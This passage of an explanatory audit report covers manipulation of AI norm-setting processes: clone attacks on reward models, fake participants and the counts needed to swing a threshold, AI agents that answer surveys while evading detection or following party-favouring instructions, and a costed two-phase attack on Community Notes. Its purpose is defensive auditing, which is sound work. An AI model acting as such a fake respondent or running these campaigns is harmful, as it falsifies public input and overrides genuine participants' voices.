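$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}$$

When people disagree, a single set of scores generally can't reproduce all their choices. With enough data, and if each text can be given any score, the fitted scores rank the texts by their average win rate against all the texts in the data, which is essentially a Borda count. Adding a near-duplicate of a text effectively counts that text twice in the other texts' averages.

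*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives a small example in which 40 percent of people prefer $a$ to $b$ to $c$, 30 percent prefer $c$ to $a$ to $b$, and 30 percent prefer $b$ to $c$ to $a$. People usually choose the text they prefer but sometimes pick the other one. The table shows how often each text wins, counting a text's comparison with itself as 50 percent.

| Text | Against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Average | Average after adding a copy of *c* |
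|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 50% | 64% | 45% | **53%** | 51% |
| *b* | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | **53%** |
| *c* | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Nobody's preferences have changed, but $b$ now ranks first because it does well against $c$ and is compared with it twice. If $b$ is the company's norm, the company gains by copying $c$, a norm it doesn't want. Copying $b$ would backfire, since $a$ does well against $b$ and $a$'s average would rise to 56 percent. An auditor who duplicates only the company's own text would therefore miss the attack that copies $c$.

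Procaccia and colleagues propose a repair that gives less weight to texts in crowded areas:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, like points on a map.
2. Divide the whole map among the texts, so that each gets the area that is closer to it than to any other text. A text's weight is its share of the map.
3. Multiply the importance of each comparison by the weights of the two texts in it.
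4. Fit the scores as before. The ranking now follows a weighted average win rate.

Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ each hold a third of the map. An exact copy of $c$ has to share $c$'s third, so the two get a sixth each. The weighted average for $a$ is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(50) + \tfrac{1}{3}(64) + \tfrac{1}{6}(45) + \tfrac{1}{6}(45) = 53$$

percent, exactly as before the copying. The average for $b$ also returns to 50 percent, so $a$ stays on top.

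A paraphrase lands close to the original on the map and takes some extra territory. In another of the paper's examples, three texts sit at corners of a square map, and one of them has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy a tenth of a side away from that text raises the pair's combined weight to 0.42. The increase shrinks towards zero as the copy moves closer, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that the change in everyone's scores shrinks with it. An attacker would therefore vary the wording as much as possible to spread the copies over more of the map.

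The proof assumes that people feel similarly about texts that are close together. Norms can break this assumption. For example, the company's disguised retention norm could lie very close to the deletion norm whose wording it copied, and the method would then treat the two rival norms as copies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that shares all three of the original paper's authors. It acknowledges that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding and distance measure. Designers still have to decide when two texts count as close, even though they no longer have to detect duplicates.

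The repair has had only a small practical trial. Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Adding near-copies changed the topic that the standard reward model scored highest from romance to art, while the weighted model's scores barely changed. No people rated the descriptions, and the researchers don't claim that near-copies are this harmful in practice. The repair also covers only copies of the texts being compared, so it doesn't protect against someone who submits the same judgement many times.

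### Adding copies and measuring the change

The auditor tests a whole process for these weaknesses by holding the number of people fixed and varying the number of copies. The auditor picks five accounts that support the norm from real participants' data, adds $k$ paraphrases of their opinion divided among those accounts, and reruns the predictor and the consensus rule. Repeating this for values of $k$ such as 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 gives a curve of the score against the number of copies. If each account may submit only one opinion, the auditor adds the copies to the text of that opinion, up to its length limit.

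Adding near-duplicate opinions brings in no new people and changes nobody's mind, so the curve of predicted approval should stay flat. Any rise adds directly to the approval gap. The test takes little work because the norm's text stays the same and the human reference panel only has to rate it once. If a model drafts the norm from the opinions, however, the copies can change the text, and the panel has to rate each new draft that could win.

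A few comparison runs help to explain a curve that isn't flat:

| What the auditor adds | Expected change in a process that counts people | What the run reveals |
|---|---|---|
| *k* paraphrases from the same five people | None | Whether the attack works |
| *k* exact copies from the same five people | None | Whether the process catches the easiest case |
| *k* texts of similar length on another topic, from the same five people | None | Whether extra text alone moves the score |
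| *k* copies of a rival statement | None | Whether copying helps indirectly, as in the reward-model example |
| Opinions from *k* new, real supporters | A rise | Whether the process still responds to genuine support |

The last run matters because a process that ignores all new opinions would also produce a flat curve.

Testing a single value of $k$ could be misleading. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026), which studied how repeated text changes models' answers, reports that the effect can level off, appear only after many repetitions, or never appear. Under a sum like CoVal-full's, by contrast, the unnormalised total rises by 10 for each write-in that its author rates +10. The auditor should report the effect at every $k$ tested and the smallest $k$ that changes the decision.

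The order of the opinions can matter even more than the copies. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with four independent product reports, presenting the reports separately raised one model's support by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. Because such effects can nearly cancel in the average, which was −4 here, the auditor should shuffle the opinions several times at each value of $k$ and report the spread as well as the average.

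### Missing copies and merging real opinions

The obvious defence is to remove duplicates before reading or counting the opinions. *When Models Disagree* (2026) found that 475 of 1,260 US public comments on one proposal were near-duplicates of nine campaign templates. It looked for comments whose first 500 characters were identical, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This method catches form letters with a paragraph added at the end, but misses those with even one word changed in the opening sentence. It also exempts comments shorter than 350 characters, which would include many opinions about a norm.

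*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) grouped 42.3 million comments with MinHash, which estimates how much wording two texts share and so tolerates small edits. But a language model can easily write paraphrases that share little wording. In Liu and colleagues' test, neither exact matching nor MinHash linked any of the rewrites in different genres to their common source. Comparing sentence embeddings did separate the copies from the independent reports, but the researchers had built both from tidy templates, which probably made the task easier than it would be with real opinions.

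Software that looks only at the text can't always tell whether duplicate opinions came from one person or several. Two people may independently write "Chatbots should delete my details", or one person may write it twice, and the text is the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues prove this limit in general terms.

A stricter filter also merges more real opinions. Suppose 200 people support a norm and 200 oppose it, and 60 of the supporters happen to give the same simple reason in similar words. If the filter keeps only one of those 60, support falls from 50 percent to 41 percent (141 of 341). This error penalises the side whose members agree with one another or borrow a campaign's wording. Merging can also lose a detail that only one opinion contains, such as an exception for medical information. Spangher and colleagues extracted claims only from representative comments in each group, so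 they could easily miss a sentence that one person added to a form letter.

Crude filters can disproportionately exclude ordinary people. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) excluded comments shorter than two pages from its study of AI rulemaking, on the grounds that they rarely contain much substance. That removed 10,452 comments, about 80 percent of them written by individuals. This filter may suit a study of the evidence people cite, but a measure of approval that used it would mostly reflect the views of organisations.

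The auditor can measure how many copies the filter misses by running it on the paraphrases from the injection test, which the auditor wrote. To measure how often the filter wrongly merges separate opinions, the auditor can run it on pairs of similar opinions from different verified people, including some pairs that differ in one important detail, and count how many it merges. Reporting both error rates at several filter settings lets readers see how much lowering one raises the other.

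The harm from a wrong merge depends on how the process uses the merged opinions. If it discards them, the people who wrote them are not counted. But it could group similar texts only to stop a model from reading the same argument fifty times, and still count each author once. The 60 supporters would then keep their 60 votes, and the company's five accounts would have five votes however much they wrote. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping every distinct point in the grouped text, which would preserve details too. Counting authors is therefore a better defence than counting distinct texts, but it works only if each account belongs to a different person.

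## Fake participants: how they enter and how many are needed

Counting authors instead of texts stops the company from gaining influence by submitting many paraphrases, but the company can still register more authors. A *fake participant*, also called a Sybil, is an account that does not represent a distinct, eligible person. The account may use an invented name, be someone's second account, or use the name of a real person who doesn't know about it.

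A preference predictor makes each fake account more useful to the person controlling it. In an ordinary vote, that person has to vote on every norm. With a predictor, they enter a profile and a few opinions once, and the model then estimates the account's approval of any norm the process considers. If a process scores 200 draft norms, 50 fake accounts contribute 10,000 predicted votes, some of them on norms written after the accounts signed up.

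An attacker who invents participants gives up some control over the result, because the predictor has to infer that each invented person likes the norm. The damage also depends on the predictor's design. If it reads each participant's data separately, as Fish and colleagues' did, the fakes count toward the total but the predictions for everyone else stay the same. A predictor that learns from all the participants together may also change its predictions for genuine people who resemble the fakes. An auditor can check for this by adding invented profiles to a copy of the data and comparing the genuine participants' predictions before and after.

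### The number of fakes that changes a decision

Take the simplest consensus rule, a share of approvals. The process has $n$ genuine participants, a share $p$ of them approve of the norm, and the acceptance threshold is $t$. If the attacker adds $m$ fakes who all approve, the norm passes when

$$\frac{np + m}{n + m} \ge t, \quad \text{which means} \quad m \ge \frac{n(t-p)}{1-t}$$

If the predictor has only a share $a$ of the fakes approving, the divisor becomes $a - t$, and the attack can't work at all unless $a$ is above the threshold. With 1,000 genuine participants and a threshold of 70 percent, the attacker needs these numbers:

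| Genuine approval | Fakes needed if all approve | Fakes needed if 90% approve |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 500 | 750 |
| 65% | 167 | 250 |
| 69% | 34 | 50 |

An auditor can measure $a$ by writing a few dozen profiles of the kind an attacker would write and running them through the predictor.

When the approval threshold is high, blocking a norm takes fewer fake participants than promoting one. If all the fakes disapprove, blocking takes more than $n(p-t)/t$ of them, where $n$ is the number of genuine participants, $p$ is the share of them who support the norm, and $t$ is the threshold. With 1,000 genuine participants and a 70 percent threshold, 72 fakes can block a norm that has 75 percent genuine support, while promoting a norm that has 65 percent takes 167.

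Some processes have a fixed number of places, so each fake participant keeps a genuine person out. The attacker needs the same share of fakes as before, but fewer of them. With 1,000 places and 55 percent approval among genuine people, the attacker needs 334 accounts, about a third of the places, instead of 500.

Organisers usually face the reverse problem. They can see the approval $q$ in the whole pool and suspect that up to a share $f$ of the pool is fake. If every fake approves, then $q = (1-f)p + f$, so genuine approval is at least

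$$\frac{q - f}{1 - f}$$

With 72 percent observed approval and up to 10 percent fakes, genuine approval could be as low as 69 percent if all the fakes approve, or as high as $q/(1-f)$, or 80 percent, if they all disapprove. Both figures assume that the predictions for genuine people are correct, so an auditor also has to allow for errors in those predictions.

### What AI agents can do

An attacker who needs 500 fakes can have an AI agent write their answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that answers surveys as an invented person with a given age, race, education, income, state and party. It remembers its earlier answers and can imitate reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini model, it took 20 attention checks 300 times each and failed 10 of the 6,000 trials.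 To catch AI respondents, survey designers also use questions that are easy for an AI and hard for a person, such as a request for Fortran code, but the agent declined 97.7 percent of those.

In the experiment most relevant to norms, Westwood added an instruction to favour one political party while still reporting the invented person's own affiliation. The Republican share on a question about the 2028 presidential election went from 38 percent to 97 percent with a pro-Republican instruction and to 1 percent with a pro-Democratic one. The mix of reported affiliations hardly changed. (Accounts that pose as members of an opposing group are a particular danger to bridging rules.)

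Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents, and so few fakes would have been enough because the candidates were nearly tied. Raising a norm's approval from 65 percent to a 70 percent threshold would take 267 fakes added to a pool of that size.

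These experiments tested how well an agent answers questions. Most of them left out the part of the system that fills in web pages, to save time. The agent never joined a commercial survey panel, and an attacker would still have to obtain accounts on one.

Westwood put the cost of generating the answers at about five cents per survey. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) used three small open models on a single machine to complete 600 runs of a test survey in about three hours. The models passed the attention checks on both question pages every time, helped by page code that specified what each field would accept. At that speed, 500 fake responses would take about two and a half hours.

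*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ready-made combinations of model and browser software, with 40 runs of each. The three fully open combinations cost only electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. Every combination failed at least one check, but which checks they failed varied. Two commercial agents were detectable because they pasted text, which the open ones never did. The open ones always followed an instruction hidden in the page, which the fully commercial ones ignored. A process that relied on either check alone would have missed several agents.

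Rilla and colleagues compared the agents' answers with those of 3,242 people and found that the two groups differed much more in their free-text answers than in timing or ratings. This is encouraging for processes that collect written opinions. However, the measure compares the average agent answer with the average human answer, so it doesn't give the odds of catching any single account. An attacker could also tune agents to write like the human sample, which nobody had done here, or mix several models.

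Examining everything an account submits may help with detection. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that AI use shows up both in single answers and in patterns across all of a respondent's answers. If a predictor collects only a paragraph from each participant, a detector has little data to examine.

### The dispute over how common they are

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood overstated the danger. They distinguish people who get help from a chatbot, agents that complete a survey when given the link, and agents that stay in a panel and take part repeatedly without being caught. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second kind. A panel such as Prolific keeps a long record of each account's behaviour and devices, so an agent would have to build a credible history there. The *Proceedings of the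 National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply, and its authors posted it as a preprint. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Their main point is sound because passing a quiz isn't the same as holding an account. Their complaint that Westwood withheld the code is only partly fair. Westwood published the code that generates the answers but held back the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse.

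Two large studies have since tried to count the agents. Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026). They detected agents in 11 to 16 percent of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in at most 1 percent on every other platform. The detected responses looked more like those of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which had correctly classified 125 agent surveys and 124 human ones in a trial. Westwood objected that outsiders can't test the detector.

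The independent estimates are higher. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) gave a survey containing 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, several kinds of AI agent, and 893 respondents on seven platforms. The study kept the five tests that people rarely failed and ordinary agents often failed. Only 2.4 percent of the people surveyed in person failed any of the five. The last column below applies the formula for genuine approval to a norm with 72 percent observed approval, assuming that everyone who failed any of these tests is a fake participant who approves of the norm.

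| Platform | Failed at least one test | Lowest genuine approval |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% | 70% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 69% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 69% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 68% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 67% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 65% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% | 53% |

This reading is pessimistic, because some of those who failed were probably real people who pasted text or looked up answers, and Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from the rate among people tested in person. Still, the choice of platform alone can determine whether a 70 percent threshold is meaningful.

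Zhang and colleagues also asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, which is close to a question about an AI norm. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. The Mechanical Turk average was 2.33 with the suspect responses and 1.22 without them, and only the first differed significantly from the average of 0.86 among people tested in person. Fake or careless respondents therefore made a permissive view of AI look far more popular than it was, though nobody had set out to promote it.

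Response times alone are weak evidence that a participant is an AI agent. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots caused the odd response-time patterns in one of their Prolific datasets. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026) disputed that inference. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers were insufficient but maintained that such studies are vulnerable.

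Real people who let a chatbot answer for them are a separate problem from fake participants. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of the submissions, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted ones. About 55 percent of the assisted submissions used AI for something personal, such as an attitude or preference, and a predictor given such an answer would learn the chatbot's opinion. Researchers paid for nearly all the assisted submissions, including all 60 submissions that had been decided and whose instructions visibly banned AI. The workers may also have used other chatbots, which the study couldn't detect. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*,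 surveyed 250 people and suspected AI help in under 10 percent of responses on Prolific and over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk, but found no autonomous agents.

The low rates on good panels are reassuring about everyday fraud, but they are weak evidence about a targeted attack. Survey fraudsters want to be paid, so they spread their effort over thousands of studies and stop when the costs exceed the fee. The designer of the most evasive agent in Zhang and colleagues' study knew all the tests, and none of the four it was run against caught it, but each survey cost $6.23 and paid $1. The researchers reasonably conclude that nobody would use it to earn money. A company that wants a norm adopted doesn't need to profit from the surveys. Five hundred of them at that price would cost $3,115, which is trivial for a software company, so the only serious obstacle left is getting 500 accounts.

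### Comments under other people's names

One way to get accounts is to use real people's names. When Southern California's air-quality regulator proposed new rules for gas appliances, it received more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The agency contacted 172 of the people named on the comments. Five replied, and three of them said they had not written the comments. The company whose platform sent the comments denied wrongdoing.

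If the three denials are accurate, at least three comments carried the names of people who hadn't written them. That is serious, but it doesn't show how common the practice was. Because 167 of the 172 people never answered, the number of false attributions could be anywhere from 3 to 170. Even if the five who replied were a random selection, three out of five is compatible with a true rate between about 15 and 95 percent. They probably weren't random, since people who find their names on a stranger's letter have a reason to reply, while those who clicked a campaign's button months ago may have forgotten it. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points would take nearly 100 replies, which means contacting more than 3,000 people at the same response rate.

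No preference predictor was involved, but a process that turned each comment into a profile would have gained 20,000 participants, all opposed. Looking the names up in a public register wouldn't have helped much, because they belonged to real people, and the only effective check would have been to ask those people whether they had sent the comments.

### Voting rules that tolerate some fakes

Another approach is to assume that some fakes will get in and choose a rule that limits what they can do. The strictest such rules are *false-name-proof*, meaning that nobody ever gains by voting several times under different names. One example is adopting a norm only if nobody objects. A single objection already blocks the norm, so fake opponents add nothing and fake supporters can't outvote it.

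That rule is useless for most public decisions, and the alternatives have drawbacks too. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) considers rules that are false-name-proof and also never reward people for not voting. If voters may rank the options in any order, no such rule can treat all the options equally, so some option must have a built-in advantage.

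A more practical line of work gives that advantage to the status quo, an idea that *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) developed. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, use two requirements for a vote on a single proposal:

- *Safety*: fakes can't push through a change that the majority of genuine voters don't want.
- *Liveness*: genuine voters can still bring about a change if they all want it, even if every fake opposes it.

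The rule adds imaginary votes for the status quo, one for each possible fake account. If up to 100 of 1,000 accounts are fake, it adds 100 votes against the proposal, so the proposal needs more than 550 supporters. This is equivalent to requiring a supermajority of more than $(1+f)/2$, where $f$ is the share of fakes. The formula for genuine approval gives the same threshold. If $q$ is the share of accounts that support the proposal, $(q-f)/(1-f)$ exceeds one half exactly when $q$ exceeds $(1+f)/2$.

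| Share of fakes | Approval the norm must exceed | Genuine approval needed if every fake opposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | More than 100% |

When one third of the accounts are fake, no rule can satisfy both safety and liveness. For example, suppose 300 of 900 accounts are fake, and the vote is 600 for a norm and 300 against. If all 600 genuine people support the norm and the fakes oppose it, liveness requires the process to adopt it. If the genuine people are split 300 to 300 and the fakes support the norm, it has no genuine majority, so safety requires the process to reject it. The votes look the same in both cases, so any rule gets one of them wrong. If a norm needs the support of 70 percent of genuine people instead of a majority, the same argument puts the limit at about 23 percent fakes.

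Low turnout makes things worse. Let $\sigma$ be the fakes' share and $\mu$ the share of genuine people who stay away, both out of everybody, fakes included. Meir and colleagues prove that both guarantees are possible only if

$$3\sigma + 2\mu < 1$$

when the absentees could hold any views. If half the population stays away, no rule can meet this condition even without a single fake. If the people who take part are a random selection of the public, the condition relaxes to $3\sigma + \mu < 1$. In a large population, that works out to fakes making up less than a third of the accounts that take part, however few people that is. A process that recruits at random can therefore hope for a guarantee that an open sign-up page can't offer.

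For AI norms, giving the status quo an advantage is also a political choice. If chatbots already keep personal details by default, a supermajority rule protects the company's current practice, and the company needs fakes only to block reform. With 20 percent fakes on its side, 74 percent of genuine participants could want the details deleted and still lose. The theorems also assume that the process uses people's actual votes. If a predictor overestimates genuine participants' support for a norm, the safety guarantee can fail even when there are no more fakes than the rule allows for.

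### Checking who people are

Every rule of this kind needs an upper limit on the share of fakes, and the surest way to lower that share is to check that participants are real. Survey companies do this to varying degrees. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes checks on phone numbers, public records and location. In Zhang and colleagues' later study, 8.6 percent of Verasight's respondents still failed a detection test, a significantly higher share than among people tested in person. The checks may stop most invented people without stopping real members from delegating their answers.

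A check at sign-up also does not catch accounts that are later transferred to someone else. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, investigated suspicious respondents on Mechanical Turk. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96 percent of them used the Indian English name, and video interviews confirmed that they were people. Litman also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker accounts. Westwood notes that identity checks confirm who starts a survey but not who finishes it.

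Stricter checks also exclude some real people, who may differ from those who remain. Suppose 1,000 genuine people want to take part and 55 percent of them approve of the company's data-retention norm. The organisers ask for a passport scan, and 100 people drop out, only 25 of whom approve. Approval among the remaining 900 rises to 58 percent. The company would have had to add 80 approving fakes to produce the same shift. Such a bias is quite likely on this topic, because people who dislike handing over documents probably also dislike chatbots that remember their details. Westwood warns that harder screening questions also tend to filter out people with less education and non-native speakers.

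Anonymity also matters, because people may not say what they think about sexual content or political bias in chatbots if their name is attached, and a preference predictor stores a more revealing profile than a ballot does. A separate organisation can check each person's identity and issue a single-use code, so that the process stores opinions under the code without learning the name. This limits each person to one account, but people can still sell their codes, and anonymity is lost if the two organisations can match their records. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) lists spoken or webcam answers as another effective measure with privacy costs.

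Recruiting by invitation avoids much of this. If the organisers draw addresses at random and post a code to each, an attacker can't volunteer, and the company would have to find hundreds of strangers and buy their codes. Westwood thinks polls recruited this way are probably immune to the attack. Invitations are slower and more expensive than a sign-up page, and they miss people without a fixed address, but participants don't have to show a passport.

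Where sign-up has to stay open, the organisers can verify a random sample of accounts in person or by video instead of checking everyone. They have to count accounts that never respond as possible fakes, because otherwise an attacker could avoid detection by not responding. If 180 out of 200 sampled accounts belong to distinct, eligible people and the other 20 don't respond, the worst-case estimate is 10 percent fakes, give or take about 4 points of sampling error. A norm with 75 percent observed approval would then have at least 72 percent approval among genuine participants if 10 percent of accounts were fake, and at least about 71 percent if 14 percent were.

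## Coordinated accounts that imitate agreement across opposing groups

Under a bridging rule, a fake account's effect depends on the group it appears to belong to. Suppose two groups of 500 people approve of the company's norm at 90 and 60 percent, and the process requires a group-aware score of 0.723, as Collective Constitutional AI did. The score is 0.54 (0.90 × 0.60). Fake accounts in the first group can't raise it above 0.60, however many there are, so bridging rules resist simple vote-stuffing.

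Software that measures agreement across opposing groups can be manipulated, because it infers each person's viewpoint from their past answers, and a coordinated group can choose its answers. A company could therefore have its accounts answer other questions the way an opposing group does and then approve of the norm it favors.

### Fakes in the second group

The company needs approval in the second group to reach 80.3 percent, since 0.90 × 0.803 is 0.723. With $m$ approving fakes in that group, the condition is

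$$0.90 \times \frac{300 + m}{500 + m} \ge 0.723$$

which takes 517 of them, more than the group's real membership. (This ignores a small smoothing correction that Polis applies to the approval rates.) Moving some of the fakes to the first group wouldn't reduce the total.

Smaller groups take fewer fake accounts to manipulate. If the second group had only 100 members, 104 fakes would be enough. Collective Constitutional AI found groups of 708 and 386 people, and an attack on the smaller one at the same approval rates would have taken 400 fakes. But most participants never voted on most statements. A typical statement had about 140 votes, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group, so 52 fakes who all voted on it could have been enough. A preference predictor removes this weakness because it estimates everyone's approval of every statement, so the fakes have to outweigh the whole group again.

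Blocking a norm is much easier. If both groups approve of a norm at 90 percent, its score is 0.81, and adding 61 fake accounts that disapprove to one group brings the score below the cut-off.

An opponent may need even fewer fake accounts if the software sorts them into a group of their own. Without smoothing, a third group in which nobody approves would multiply the score by zero. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says the measure intentionally lets a single small group united in opposition keep a statement's score low, even if every other group supports it unanimously. Smoothing adds one to the approvals and two to the votes, so a group of ten disapproving fake accounts counts as having 8 percent approval, and the score still falls from 0.81 to 0.07.

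Fake accounts that form a separate group can also help a promoter if the software always forms exactly two groups. Suppose the fakes' answers are so unusual that they fill one group, leaving all 1,000 real people in the other. The real people's combined approval is 75 percent, the fakes' is 100 percent, and the score is 0.75, which passes. The number of accounts needed for either trick depends on the clustering method, so an auditor has to test both on the actual software.

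Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structure of Bridging* that relying on a single division into groups can also miss important disagreements. One of the measures they propose doesn't use fixed groups. For every pair of people who approve of a statement, it adds up how often the two disagree on the other statements. On real voting data, their measures handled missing votes much better than the Polis method did.

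Coordinated accounts could also exploit this measure by deliberately disagreeing with one another. Suppose the two groups of 500 disagree on 40 percent of the other statements, and people within a group never disagree. Adding 100 real supporters, 60 in the first group and 40 in the second, raises the norm's score by 6 percent. Adding 100 fake accounts, split into halves that give opposite answers on all the other statements, raises it by 44 percent. The measure stops a small cluster from vetoing a norm, but it still relies on answers that participants choose.

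### How Community Notes scores a note

The best evidence on whether accounts can get the viewpoints they want comes from crowdsourced fact-checking. On the social network X, users can write a short note explaining why a post is misleading. Other users rate the note, and X shows it publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have similar systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, studied the formula at the core of X's system, which Meta also uses. It counts "Helpful" as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0, and predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

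$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the average tendency of all users to rate notes as helpful.
- $i_u$ is how lenient this user is compared with others.
- $f_u$ is the user's viewpoint and $f_n$ the note's, both on a single scale that usually corresponds to political orientation. Their product raises the prediction when the two match.
- $i_n$ is the note's score, the part of its ratings that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.

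The software chooses all these values together so that the predictions come close to the real ratings, while penalizing large values. The note can go public if $i_n$ is above 0.40.

With the users' values held fixed, this is the same as fitting a straight line to a note's ratings. Each rating is a point, with the user's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating, adjusted for leniency, on the vertical. The slope of the line is $f_n$, and its height at viewpoint zero is $i_n$. Support from one side mostly changes the slope, while support from both sides raises $i_n$.

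The table applies the formula to an invented note with 69 ratings, about the average on X. Every rater has a viewpoint of −0.5 and average leniency, and rates the note "Helpful". The penalty weights come from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

| Ratings | Score |
|---|---|
| The original 69 | 0.275 |
| Any number of further "Helpful" ratings from −0.5 | At most 0.293 |
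| The 69, plus three "Helpful" ratings from +0.5 | 0.417 |
| The 69, plus one "Helpful" rating from −1 | 0.287 |
| The 69, plus one "Not Helpful" rating from −1 | 0.328 |

This note stays unpublished however much support it gets from one place on the scale, but it is published if three accounts that seem to come from the other side support it.

In the last row, a "Not Helpful" rating from an account at −1 surprisingly raises the note's score, and by more than a "Helpful" rating from the same account would. All the support comes from the left, so the line slopes downwards from left to right. The new low point at −1 pulls the left end down, while the 69 points at −0.5 hold the line roughly in place there. This makes the slope gentler, so the line is higher when it reaches zero. The formula now attributes less of the note's support to its viewpoint and more to its quality, though nobody on the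 other side has rated it. Selvam and colleagues, who call this effect arguably undesirable, prove that it can happen only when the existing raters are tightly clustered on one side and the new one is further out in the same direction.

### The attack in two phases

In the first phase, the attacker's accounts rate existing notes so that the formula assigns them a range of viewpoints. In the second, they all rate the target note "Helpful", and the formula treats their support as agreement between people with opposing views. The attacker doesn't break into anything or exploit a bug.

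The first phase is harder because the attacker has to know how a given rating will change an account's estimated viewpoint. X publishes its code and ratings, with a 48-hour delay, so Selvam and colleagues trained a small model to estimate a note's score and viewpoint from its text. They then simulated 100 accounts, assigned each a target viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and had it rate 100 randomly chosen notes accordingly. After the software refitted everything, the accounts' viewpoints ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. They did all of this on a copy of X's public data from January 2025, which held 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, and did not affect the live site.

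Selvam and colleagues measured how much work the second phase takes using a note's *Manipulation Resistance Score*, the smallest number of extra ratings that would lift it over the 0.40 threshold. Finding the exact minimum would mean checking every possible set of ratings, so they approximated it by repeatedly adding the single most effective rating and refitting the note. They did this for notes less than two weeks old, since X locks a note's status after that.

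| Notes with a starting score below | Could pass with fewer than 10 ratings, viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | The same, viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated "Not Helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (25th percentile) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is 10.7 percent of notes below the median, and the figure for all notes below the threshold is 31.6 percent. Both figures assume that the attacker can place accounts anywhere from −1 to 1. Real users occupy that range, but the simulated accounts reached only the narrower one, so the slightly lower figures of 7.0 and 27.2 percent are better supported. Imprecise placement also made little difference. When Selvam and colleagues randomly moved each viewpoint by up to 0.15, 99 percent of cases took at most one more rating.

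The attack therefore works well on notes that were already fairly close to passing, but it is nearly useless for notes that most people reject. This suggests that the main concern is contested norms just short of the threshold.

### What an attack costs

Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as

$$C = c_m + n_v n_a c_a + n_v c_v$$

Here $c_m$ is the cost of training the model that reads notes, $n_v$ the number of ratings needed, $n_a$ the number of accounts needed per rating, $c_a$ the cost of an account and $c_v$ the cost of casting a rating. Training costs almost nothing. Each account needs a phone number, which costs about $3 a month. Casting a rating takes ten seconds, which costs about 5 cents at California's minimum wage. Ten ratings from ten accounts therefore cost $30.50.

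That estimate is too low even by the paper's own figures. X requires accounts to be at least six months old before they can rate notes, and six months of phone service for ten accounts costs $180. The estimate also leaves out the first phase, which adds 1,000 ratings, or $50, if each account rates 100 notes as in the simulation. The total is then about $230, still trivial for a company or a campaign.

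The more serious omission is X's other safeguards, which the study did not test:

- X looks for accounts that often rate the same notes in the same way, and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and a note that does badly has to collect more ratings.
- A note needs at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of the scale.

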